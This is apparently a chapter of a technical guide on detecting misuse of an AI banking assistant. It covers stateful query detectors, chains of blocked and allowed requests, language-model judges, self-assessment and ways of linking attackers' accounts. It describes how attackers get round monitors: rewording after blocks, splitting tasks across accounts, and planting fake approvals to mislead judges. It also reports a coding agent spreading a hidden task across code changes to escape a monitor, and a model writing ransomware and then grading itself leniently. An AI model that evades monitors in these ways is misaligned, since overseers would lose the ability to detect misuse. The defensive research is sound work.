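Researchers first studied this problem in attacks that alter pictures to fool image classifiers. In the 2019 detector from Chen and colleagues, a neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar numbers even after a small shift or rotation. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the query if the average is below a threshold, which the designers set so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training pictures would trigger it.

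Two standard attacks needed averages of 325,200 and 14,720 queries to succeed, and the detector flagged them 6,377 and 288 times. It clears its memory after every flag and needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it can flag at most one query in 51, and it came very close to that rate. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but an attacker who lost an account at each flag would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

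Attackers may be able to get that many accounts, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those of all users. It coarsely rounds the pixel values of each queried picture, then slides a small window along the picture and computes a hash at each position. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint and flags the query if more than 25 of them match any earlier fingerprint. Changing one pixel affects only the windows that contain it, so two slightly different versions of a picture still share most of their hashes. The hashes also depend on a secret value, so an attacker can't easily predict which ones Blacklight will keep.

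Blacklight detected all five attacks on four classifiers, after an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the fifth. In a direct comparison, it caught between 69 and 99.6 per cent of each attack's queries, while the 2019 detector, which can flag at most one query in 51, caught less than 2 per cent. When Blacklight rejected the queries it caught, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its fingerprints at regular resets, but even with the fastest attack and daily resets, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would have needed about three years on average.

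Boundary detection, from 2022, uses the classifier's scores instead of the similarity of the pictures. It flags an account that sends many pictures whose two most likely labels are almost equally probable. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) objects that an attacker whose queries land near the boundary between two labels is already close to success. Using the bank's near misses as a signal has the same drawback. The first near miss was request 4, at 0.46, and the input filter had already let it through.

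In 2023 Feng and colleagues defeated several similarity detectors by adapting their queries to the detectors' decisions. Loosening the similarity threshold would catch more of these queries but also flag more harmless ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved this for a simplified detector and confirmed the trade-off with up to a million pictures. In the simplest version, the detection rate can't exceed 1 − m(1 − f), where m is the chance that the attacker's change is large enough to give a typical picture a different fingerprint, and f is the false-positive rate per query. If m is 90 per cent and f is 1 per cent, the detector catches at most about 11 per cent of the altered queries. But larger changes also give the attacker less information about the original picture, which can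 slow or stop the attack.

### Judging the shape of a sequence

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined the structure of the whole query sequence rather than the similarity between any two queries. Its detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a minimum. In an attack, these links usually form a recognisable pattern, because the attacker tries many small changes to one picture, moves to a better picture, and repeats the process. Harmless queries form small, scattered groups.

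The detector adds up the similarities within each linked group and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually large totals. A neural network then examines the shape of those groups. In one set of tests, removing the neural network raised the share of harmless queries wrongly flagged from zero to an average of 5.3 per cent.

The complete detector caught 96 per cent of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of harmless ones. When attackers adapted their queries to the detector's decisions, 4 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 78 per cent against Blacklight and 88 per cent against PIHA, another similarity detector. The detector was slower, taking about 20 queries to flag an ordinary attack, while the other two took about five. Some adapted attacks still succeeded up to 20 per cent of the time, because they finished within ten queries and the detector doesn't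 examine a group of queries until it has more than 15.

Li and colleagues tested detectors on harmless queries that resemble each other, which is the most relevant case for the bank. They treated the frames of 100 face videos as separate queries. Blacklight flagged 31.7 per cent of the frames, PIHA 23.7 per cent and Query Provenance Analysis 0.23 per cent. Similarity alone was a poor sign of an attack, and analysing the structure of the sequence removed most of the false alarms.

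### Do the scores move with the attacker?

The 2026 method from Lee and colleagues comes closest to measuring falling scores. Its first stage groups similar queries, using a randomised comparison that is harder for attackers to predict. The second stage records a "soft label" for each query in a group, which is the probability the classifier gives to the label it chose for the group's first query. In an attack, these probabilities tend to drift as each query builds on the last. Lee and colleagues expect them to vary independently for harmless pictures that look alike, such as stills from a security camera.

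The method checks for drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a sequence are related to earlier ones. In its simplest form, the test computes Q = n(n + 2)ρ²/(n − 1), where n is the number of values and ρ is the correlation between each value and the next. After at least 15 queries, the method flags a group if a Q this large would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time if the values were independent.

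In tests on two image collections, the method flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of 600 harmless ones, which included camera stills and copies of a picture with random noise. With its standard settings, Blacklight also flagged all 200 attacks, but it flagged 387 of the harmless sequences too. Tuning Blacklight removed those false alarms but made it miss more than half the attacks. Zero false alarms in 600 sequences is a good result, but a method that wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of harmless sequences would still have about a 30 per cent chance of achieving it. At the bank, that rate would mean 100 false alarms a day across 50,000 conversations.

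For the bank's eight scores, ρ is about 0.59 and Q is about 4.0. Chance would produce a Q this large about 4.4 per cent of the time, so the account would not be flagged even without the minimum of 15 queries. The count of falling pairs gave a much smaller probability because it tests specifically for a steady rise or fall, while the Ljung–Box test covers any relation between neighbouring values. The Ljung–Box test is also imprecise with only eight values.

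A more basic problem with applying the method to a chatbot is that honest customers react to the classifier. A security camera doesn't, so there is no reason to expect its scores to follow the verdicts. After a block, an honest customer changes the question to get past the filter, which produces the same kind of drift that the method treats as evidence of an attack.

### Why text is harder

An attacker who alters pictures has to keep the final picture close to the original, or a person would notice the change. This limit makes the attacker's queries similar, and Blacklight depends on that similarity. Text attackers have no comparable limit, because they can replace every word of a request and keep the goal. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, left language for future work.

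Comparing meanings instead of words solves part of the problem, but it also matches many harmless requests. If 5 per cent of the bank's 500,000 daily requests ask for last month's payments, 25,000 messages a day mean nearly the same thing. As Sabolić and colleagues point out, honest users of language models often send similar requests, so a group of similar requests isn't suspicious by itself.

Small differences in text can also matter more than large ones. Changing one digit of an account number can turn a harmless request into a hostile one, yet might barely change the embedding. The embedding might change much more when an attacker rewrites a request at length in polite language, even if the goal stays the same. For the bank, the account number in a tool call is often a better guide to the goal than any measure of message similarity, but a service whose assistant only writes text has no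 such field to compare.

### A chain of verdicts

A monitor can model the order of the verdicts instead of comparing texts. One such model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next verdict depends only on the current one. The corrected sequential test is already a simple example, because it gives a block less weight after another block than after an allow. The bank could extend it by recording whether the second block came from a later control.

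Suppose that after a block, 60 per cent of honest customers' next requests pass, 38 per cent fail at the same control or an earlier one, and 2 per cent fail at a later one. For attackers, suppose the figures are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. These invented figures keep the corrected test's chances of a second block, which were 40 per cent for honest customers and 60 per cent for attackers. A second block at the same control now multiplies Λ by 0.40/0.38, or 1.05, which is almost no evidence. A block at a later control multiplies it by 0.20/0.02, or 10.

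The three filter blocks raise the example account's score to only about 33. The model's refusal raises it to 332, and the first blocked tool call raises it to about 3,300. The harmless request 6 lowers the score to about 2,200. Request 7, another blocked tool call, counts as a block after an allow and raises the score to 66,000. This crosses the boundary of 9,900 one request before the attacker gets past the tool check. The earlier version of the test never flagged this account.

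The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent. If 10 per cent of honest customers' next requests failed at a later control and 30 per cent at the same or an earlier one, the account would end the evening at about 8,500, with no flag. The bank can measure these shares from its own traffic, but the attackers' shares will be much harder to estimate. A chain with five possible results, an allow or a block by one of the four controls, has 25 possible steps from one result to the next. A hundred known campaigns of eight requests contain 700 steps, an average of 28 of each kind, and the rare kinds will have far fewer. If each step also depended on the result before last, there would be 125 combinations, with fewer than five examples of each on average.

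Published evidence for such chains on AI decision logs is limited. The image detectors offer indirect support, since using the order and structure of queries helped remove false alarms caused by relying on similarity alone. But those detectors used scores and images, which contain much more information than a list of blocked and allowed requests.

A chain of verdicts also doesn't show whether two requests belong to the same effort. In the bank's log, this affects when the account is flagged. If request 6 was a separate task and the monitor leaves it out, request 7 becomes a second block at the same control and hardly raises the score. The score is then about 3,500, and the account crosses the boundary only at request 8, after the call has passed the tool check.

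## Can a language model judge a whole history of requests?

A language model can help determine whether request 6 belonged to the same effort as the others, because it can read the messages. It can recognize that two differently worded requests ask for the same stranger's payments, or that several harmless-looking tasks serve one goal. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general-purpose models detect misuse relatively well even with a basic prompt. The practical questions are how much history the model should read and how far to trust its answer.

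### Four ways to read a history

Suppose an account at the bank has had 100 conversations of ten requests each. A request and its reply take about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a conversation summary takes 200. The table orders the options by how much the model reads per judgement.

| What the model reads | Tokens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The newest exchange and a running risk note | 450 | Anything the note left out earlier |
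| One whole conversation, to summarise it | 3,000 | Links to other conversations |
| The 100 summaries, to summarise the account | 20,000 | Details that looked minor in each conversation |
| The full text of all 100 conversations | 300,000 | Accounts that nobody selected for reading |

The model rewrites the risk note after every exchange. Over ten exchanges it reads 4,500 tokens, more than a single summary needs, but it can raise an alarm during the conversation. However, the model can't recover details it leaves out of the note. If the note after request 5 records an attempt to see payments but leaves out account 4471, the model can't tell that request 7 names the same account. An ordinary program should therefore copy account numbers and verdicts into fixed fields of the note.

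Keeping a note may also work better than showing the model more text. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland, in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of suspicious signs as they built up caught the agent, while monitors that were just given more history missed it.

The running record can also consist of numbers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the deployed model's internal activity at every token and updates its own state as it goes. When set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful stretches of agents' work, compared with 72.7 per cent for a separate language model that read the text. With one extra graphics processor, it reduced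 the service's output speed by only 0.6 per cent. But it gives no reasons that an analyst could check, and only a company that runs the model itself can use it.

Reading every record in full takes so much computation that a simpler method has to choose which records the model reads. The model can't find attacks in the records left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests. A first scan looked through about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, about 2 per cent. An earlier, quicker search by an AI agent had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

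### Rereading the conversation after every message

In sequential monitoring, a language model rereads the whole conversation after each new message and rates how suspicious it looks. Over the bank's ten exchanges, the model reads 16,500 tokens in total, which is a strong reason to use a small one. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors of this kind in 2025 for attacks that split a task into harmless-looking pieces. Pramod and colleagues reran these monitors' prompts alongside other designs, using a small open model on tasks that attackers had split into three to thirteen parts. They allowed each design to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

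| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind it | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| Yueh-Han Chen's basic prompt | 94% | 14% |
| The same prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 26% |

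History clearly helps monitors catch split tasks, but the monitors often flag these tasks before the agent has agreed to anything harmful. Early flags matter a great deal if a flag cuts the user off, and much less if it only queues the account for review. The timing figures are also somewhat generous, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

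Refusals also cause disagreement about what counts as an error. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. But a team looking for attackers who learn from blocks would want to know about many of those requests, so a useful judge should record the user's intent separately from the agent's response.

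### Summaries of one account and of everyone

Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this after letting Claude operate a computer. A model first compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any real-world results. A second prompt then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report with a harm rating and references to typical interactions.

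Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms didn't specifically cover.

Even a complete summary can lose a detail that later matters. Suppose 30 of the bank's summaries each describe a customer who asked for recent payments and got an error. The requests could have come from an honest customer whose app keeps failing or from a thief who tried 30 different accounts. The summaries would have to include the account numbers to distinguish the two cases.

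Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first describes each conversation, for example by its topic. The system then turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price the bank could process a day's traffic for about $24.

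Clio normally protects privacy by discarding groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this filter off and lets a small number of staff trace the results to accounts. Anthropic found a set of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts after an investigation showed that they were working together.

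Clio isn't suited to finding a lone thief at the bank, because one person's conversations may never form a group. It could still help the bank tune its other controls. Tamkin and colleagues compared the groups that Anthropic's classifiers flagged with the groups that a model rated as worrying. The classifiers had missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The bank could use a similar comparison to find an innocent question that its filter keeps blocking. It would need to restrict access to the results, because private information can leak from summaries like these (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026).

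### The model rates the conversation it has just had

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest method, self-assessment, which uses the model that answered the user. After each response, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

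The method adds less than 2 per cent extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and stored intermediate results for every token in its KV cache. A separate monitor has to compute these results from the beginning, but Claude only has to process the new instruction and write about ten tokens on average. Some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power, according to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

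On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any harm that both missed. If one in 1,000 of the bank's 50,000 daily conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 39 of those 50 and about 500 harmless ones, so only 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

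Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends the worst cases to its staff. More than half of the organisations it caught this way had set off no other safety alarm in the previous month, according to another ifeng (凤凰网) report, *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026). This is better evidence for the method than the 78 per cent figure, because it shows that self-assessment found misuse the other controls had missed.

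In a test from the same report, blocking conversations as soon as self-assessment flagged them reduced the attacker's success rate on 24 forbidden tasks only from 79 to 54 per cent, because the attacker could tell from each block which message to change. When self-assessment recorded its flags silently, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. However, silent flags don't stop the first theft, and the test covered only 24 tasks.

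### Can a model that was talked round judge the user who did it?

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) objects that a separate monitor is at least isolated from whatever argument persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same model reviews the exchange straight afterwards, with the persuasive text still in its context. If Claude accepted the claim that a mailing list contained former members of a social site, it might accept that claim again when it rates the conversation.

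Anthropic's training method partly addresses this problem. The training examples include conversations in which Claude went along with a harmful request, and Claude learns only from the assessment at the end, not from the answers before it. In one example that 凤凰网 describes, Claude writes ransomware for a user who claims to be running a security exercise. It then gives the conversation the highest priority, 10, and records that it didn't refuse.

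Other evidence also suggests that answering a request and judging it are partly separate abilities. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that some leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning they may answer a request that they would label harmful if asked to classify it. This is a fault in an assistant, but it means that asking the model a second question, whether the request is harmful, can still produce the right judgement.

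The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Anthropic acknowledges that the model tends to be lenient about its own behaviour. The 78 per cent also covers conversations of every kind, and the rate could be much lower among those in which a user had persuaded Claude to comply. A sensible precaution would be to send a random sample of unflagged conversations to a different model, which sees the user's requests and the tool calls but not Claude's replies.

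### Four ways a judge goes wrong

Like any model that reads the log, the judge may follow text that an attacker planted there, such as a claim that the bank has already approved the request. Summaries make this worse, because if a message misleads the summariser, the judge receives only the misleading summary. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt of its summariser secret to make such attacks harder. The bank can also have the judge assess each conversation separately before comparing them, so that text in one can't affect the verdict on another. Text written for a log reviewer is suspicious, since an honest customer has little reason to write it. A judge that compares accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues tested, needs the same protection.

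Even when nobody attacks the judge, models miss more harmful actions as the transcript gets longer, especially when those actions are in the middle. Judging at several points helps, because each action is then near the end of the transcript for at least one judgment. Having a first model pick out the relevant passages also helps, and this design had the best timing in the tests by Pramod and colleagues.

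An update to the judge can also change the number of flags. If the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the bank will get about 500 more false flags a day, which could look like a wave of attacks. A new judge therefore needs the same side-by-side comparison as a new filter. Self-assessment needs one too whenever the main model changes, because some models catch far more violations than others. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the smallest of four models that Anthropic tested caught about 16 per cent of violations and the largest caught 96 per cent. A bank that relies on self-assessment could lose most of its ability to detect violations if it moved its customers to a smaller model to save money.

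Finally, an explanation can sound right and not match the evidence. If 4 per cent of summaries aren't accurate enough, an account with 100 summaries will have about four inadequate ones, and a fluent report may be based on one of them. A prompt can require the judge to quote its evidence, as one in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does, and a program can then check that each quotation appears in the cited row. But a real quotation may still not support the conclusion. Anthropic's reviewers therefore read the interactions that a report cited, along with a random sample of the user's other interactions.

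### Which verdicts should come from fixed rules?

A language model shouldn't decide anything that a program can look up or count. At the bank, this includes whether a customer owns an account, how many calls referred to account 4471, and which verdict came first. O'Shei argues for keeping such fixed controls alongside self-assessment, because no argument can change their results.

Permission should also come from a record. Anthropic's method lets an administrator add an approved security project to the assessment instruction. Claude then accepts work on the project's listed targets but still flags attacks on others. A user's own claim to have permission would not have this effect.

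That leaves the judge with questions of meaning, such as whether two requests have the same goal or whether a customer's explanations are consistent. The judge shouldn't close an account without a human decision. Tamkin and colleagues likewise treat Clio's groups as leads, and Anthropic takes no automatic action on them alone.

The bank can still use the judge's answer as further evidence in the sequential test. The general false-positive rate of 1 per cent would be too low here, because honest customers who have already been blocked several times look more suspicious than most. Suppose the judge flags 80 per cent of attackers with such a history and 20 per cent of honest customers with one. A flag then multiplies Λ by 4. The example account, which ended the evening at 4,560 under the corrected test, would rise to 18,240 and cross the boundary of 9,900.

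## How can requests spread over many accounts be joined up?

So far, the bank's example attacker has used only one account. Suppose they had instead sent each of the eight requests from a different stolen login. Seven of the accounts would each show one failed request and score 30, and the eighth would show only a question about branch opening hours. None would come near the boundary of 9,900. If the bank could tell that the same person was using all eight accounts, it could put the requests back in order, and the chain of verdicts would again reach 66,000 at request 7.

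A bank can join accounts by identity (who is asking) or by content (what they ask). Both methods can produce false links, which do harm. For example, if the bank mistakenly joined an honest customer's account to these eight, she would be given the score of 66,000.

| Evidence | Why one attacker's accounts share it | Honest people who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Cards are harder to get than accounts | Families, and staff with a company card |
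| Device | One person works at one computer | Households and library users |
| Network address | The attacker has only so many machines | Everyone in an office or on one mobile network |
| Sign-up time | A script opens accounts in batches | Students at the start of term |
| Similar requests | They all serve one goal | Customers with the same question on payday |
| Shared target | The attacker wants one victim's data | Everyone who pays the same energy company |
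| Reused wording | The attacker keeps what worked | People who copy a prompt from a website |

### Addresses, machines and timing

Network addresses are easy to collect but often misleading. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or thousands of people may share one address, because internet providers ran short of addresses and put many subscribers behind each one. Their employer, the network company Cloudflare, found that its customers limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others, even though bots sent a smaller share of it on average (7 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for other addresses). Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so these mistakes affect people there most.

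Suppose 200 of the bank's customers work in one office and each sends ten requests a day. If the controls block 2 per cent of these requests, about 40 blocks a day will come from the office's address, and a rule that flags any address with ten blocks will flag it every day. The sequential test wouldn't, because the other 1,960 requests pass and lower the score. But they would also keep the score low if a thief worked in the office. The bank should therefore keep a separate score for each account and treat a shared address only as a weak reason to compare accounts.

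A set of shared addresses is much better evidence than a single shared address. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) studied a day's email from 21.4 million accounts on a large webmail service. Spammers often reached one account from many infected computers, but honest people also use both a phone and a desktop. If the service had flagged every account reached from two or more addresses, 77 per cent of its flags would have been wrong. Even with a minimum of ten addresses, 32 per cent would have been wrong.

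EvilCohort instead counts the IP addresses that each pair of accounts has in common and looks for groups of accounts that share many of them. Two colleagues might share an office IP address but are unlikely to share a dozen home computers in several countries. Over five months, EvilCohort found more than a million malicious accounts on five services.

Timing can strengthen the link between accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that Facebook ran on its own traffic. The system matches two accounts' actions if they occur within a set period, such as an hour, and either come from the same address or concern the same target. The similarity of the two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions across both, with each matched pair counted once. If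 each account takes ten actions and eight match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

In one month, the system found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged over 99 per cent of the flags correct, though this check can't show how many accounts the system missed. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together because they have few machines and their customers set deadlines. Timing would therefore be weaker evidence against a thief who works alone and has no deadline.

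### Targets, habits and wording

The account number in a tool call can show what a customer wants and also link that customer to others. If several customers' sessions include requests for payments on account 4471, and none of those customers owns it, they are probably connected. But an energy company's account number would link thousands of strangers, so a shared target should be treated as stronger evidence of a connection when few honest customers ever mention it.

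A harmless request can also become informative when it is repeated. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send it, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also had identity evidence, since the accounts it attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Another company, Moonshot, used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

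*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different traces link sessions from the same campaign when the attacker's identity is hidden. It used invented attacks against separate AI agents in one organisation, and measured how often a pair of sessions from the same campaign looked more alike than a pair from different campaigns. Guessing would give 0.5. Comparing the tools an agent used, their order, and what it tried after a failure gave 0.78. Wording gave 0.71, timing 0.56, and tool use and wording together 0.82. Comparing suspicion scores from ordinary detectors gave 0.52, because equally suspicious sessions can easily come from different people.

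These links depended partly on writing style. The hardest test compared pairs by one attacker in two styles with pairs by two attackers in the same style. Wording alone scored 0.271, meaning it ranked the wrong pair higher almost three times in four, while tool use scored 0.686. Harmless sessions also formed groups when people worked in similar ways. Park and colleagues recommend using the links to choose cases for analysts, not to block people automatically. They also recommend that organisations restrict access to the style records, which may capture someone's personal writing habits.

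Privacy rules can prevent even two services in the same company from comparing customers' messages. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), developed at Microsoft, compares fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead. It removes names and account numbers, computes an embedding of the remaining text, and keeps one bit for each number in the embedding, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. It then flips some of the bits at random, so nobody can be sure what any original bit was.

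The chance of keeping a bit is e^α/(e^α + 1), where a smaller α gives more privacy. With α at 2, the system keeps each bit 88 per cent of the time. Two fingerprints of the same prompt agree on a bit if the system kept it in both or flipped it in both, which happens 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79 per cent, of the time. Unrelated prompts should agree on about half their bits. Across 1,000 bits, that means roughly 790 matches for the same prompt and 500 for unrelated ones, a difference large enough to detect despite the noise.

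BinaryShield scored 0.94 on F1, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are right. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, scored 0.77. In a larger test, BinaryShield's accuracy was 79.2 per cent, which is 93 per cent of the accuracy of the same matching without privacy protection. But a service fingerprints a prompt only after its own controls find it suspicious, so this method would rarely connect pieces of an attack that each look harmless.

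### Why one match is rarely enough

Rarity is an even bigger problem for pairs of accounts than for single accounts. If 50,000 accounts are active on the assistant in a day, they form 1.25 billion pairs. An attacker who controls 20 of those accounts controls both accounts in only 190 pairs, or one in 6.6 million.

Suppose half of the attacker's pairs of accounts send similar requests, compared with one honest pair in 1,000. A content match then multiplies the odds that a pair belongs to the attacker by 500, but only about one matching pair in 13,000 does. Suppose also that one in ten of the attacker's pairs shares a payment card, compared with one honest pair in 100,000. About one in 660 of the pairs that share a card belongs to the attacker. If the two kinds of match are independent, a pair with both has a 43 per cent chance of being the attacker's. The real chance would be lower, because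 honest users who share a card may well send similar requests too, as when a couple with a joint card both ask about the same missing payment.

The bank could improve these odds by comparing only accounts with at least one blocked request. About 18 per cent of honest customers who send ten requests each would meet that condition, as would nearly all of the attacker's accounts if the controls block 60 per cent of the attacker's requests. That leaves about 42 million pairs, still including all 190 of the attacker's, and raises the 43 per cent to about 96 per cent. However, the bank would miss an attacker who had divided the task into pieces that every control allowed. To catch such attackers, a monitor has to keep requests that are only slightly suspicious.

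### From one request to a judge that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor to catch people who give each account one harmless-looking piece of a hacking task. It uses only content and decides before the model acts on the request.

First, a language model in the monitor reads the current conversation and rates how suspicious it looks, from 0 to 1. The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues used for comparison does only this step.

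Next, the monitor computes an embedding of the conversation and assigns it to the nearest cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. Each cluster has a centre, roughly the average of its members' embeddings. If no centre is close enough, the conversation starts a new cluster. If the bank had 500,000 earlier requests in 2,000 clusters, the monitor would compare each new request with only 2,000 centres, while regrouping everything from scratch would take about 125 billion comparisons.

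The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, with the highest scores first and no exact duplicates. The monitor adds their scores together, so it can act on several signs that are each weak. Suppose the monitor refuses a request outright only at 0.80, and four customers' conversations score 0.45, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.35. Each score is well below 0.80, but they total 1.60. If the cluster's limit is 1.50, the monitor sends the case to a second judge.

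The judge is a language model that reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations from the cluster, each labelled with its session, and then allows or refuses the request. The monitor calls the judge when a cluster contains enough evidence from different sessions, or when the new request itself scores high but not high enough to be refused outright. The judge is instructed to treat the same harmful pattern in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely because it mentions a vulnerability, and not to obey any text in the conversations.

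### What the monitor caught, and at what cost

Brown and colleagues hid hacking campaigns in a stream of ordinary conversations with coding and web assistants. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 per cent of campaigns, depending on its settings. It wrongly refused a request in 2.35 to 3.09 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0 per cent of campaigns and wrongly refused a request in 2.72 per cent of harmless conversations.

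With a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor caught 65.8 per cent of campaigns and interrupted 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55 per cent at the same false-positive rate. The gain is useful, but the monitor still missed about a third of the campaigns, and at the bank it would interrupt about 735 harmless conversations a day. The test's ratio would also mean about 500 attack conversations a day at the bank, which should have far fewer, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

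The new monitor caught more campaigns at looser settings. At the same ratio of a hundred to one, it caught 85 per cent of them while interrupting 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor had to interrupt 9 per cent to catch as many. The new monitor also lowered Brown and colleagues' time-to-detect figure to 25.4 harmful steps, from 37.2 with a standard monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. That is about 30 per cent fewer, but an attacker could still do a lot of damage in 25 steps.

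The extra checks barely slowed the service for about 99 per cent of traffic, because most requests only had to be scored and assigned to a cluster. The delay from the second judge mainly affected the remaining 1 per cent, which at the bank would be about 5,000 requests a day. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

All the campaigns in these tests came from one automated attack system working on hacking exercises, so the requests within a campaign may resemble each other more than a human attacker's would. The tests also counted every such exercise as forbidden, but a real service would have to allow some of them for students and security staff.

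### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months to find weaknesses that the automated attacks had missed. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers. Unlike a real attacker, they knew how the monitor worked, could see each request's score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory.

Brown and colleagues found two main faults in the monitor. Pieces of one attack sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster had enough evidence to trigger the judge in time. They changed the monitor to assess related clusters together. The monitor also kept ambiguous conversations for too long, which caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries.

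The monitor caught 528 (82 per cent) of the 644 sessions in which the attackers planted text, such as fake approvals, to mislead the judge. It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation. Both sides kept changing their methods during the exercise, so these rates are only a rough guide to how the final version would perform.

The most useful finding for detecting adaptive attackers is that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, although nobody had designed it to. The attackers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even after they switched accounts, so the judge could compare several versions. As related text from other sessions built up, the monitor flagged more requests. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. An attacker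 who has learned what works has a good reason to reuse it on the next account, and that reuse can link the accounts.

### Clustering against repeated rewording

Sabolić and colleagues tested the same idea on automated attacks that send thousands of variations of one forbidden request. In their version of the clustering monitor, the judge reads each cluster once it has five members. If the judge finds the cluster harmful, the monitor blocks every later request that falls into it, so the attacker sees only blocks and can't learn which changes help. They tested two such attacks, neither adapted to the monitor. One attack's success rate fell from 77 per cent to 0, and the other's fell from 80 per cent to 9.

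Under the same rule, one wrong judgement about a popular subject can block every later question on it. The defence blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.35 per cent for the stateless filter alone. At the bank, that would raise the number of wrongly blocked requests from 1,750 to 17,500 a day. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built limits the effect of a mistake by judging each new request separately.

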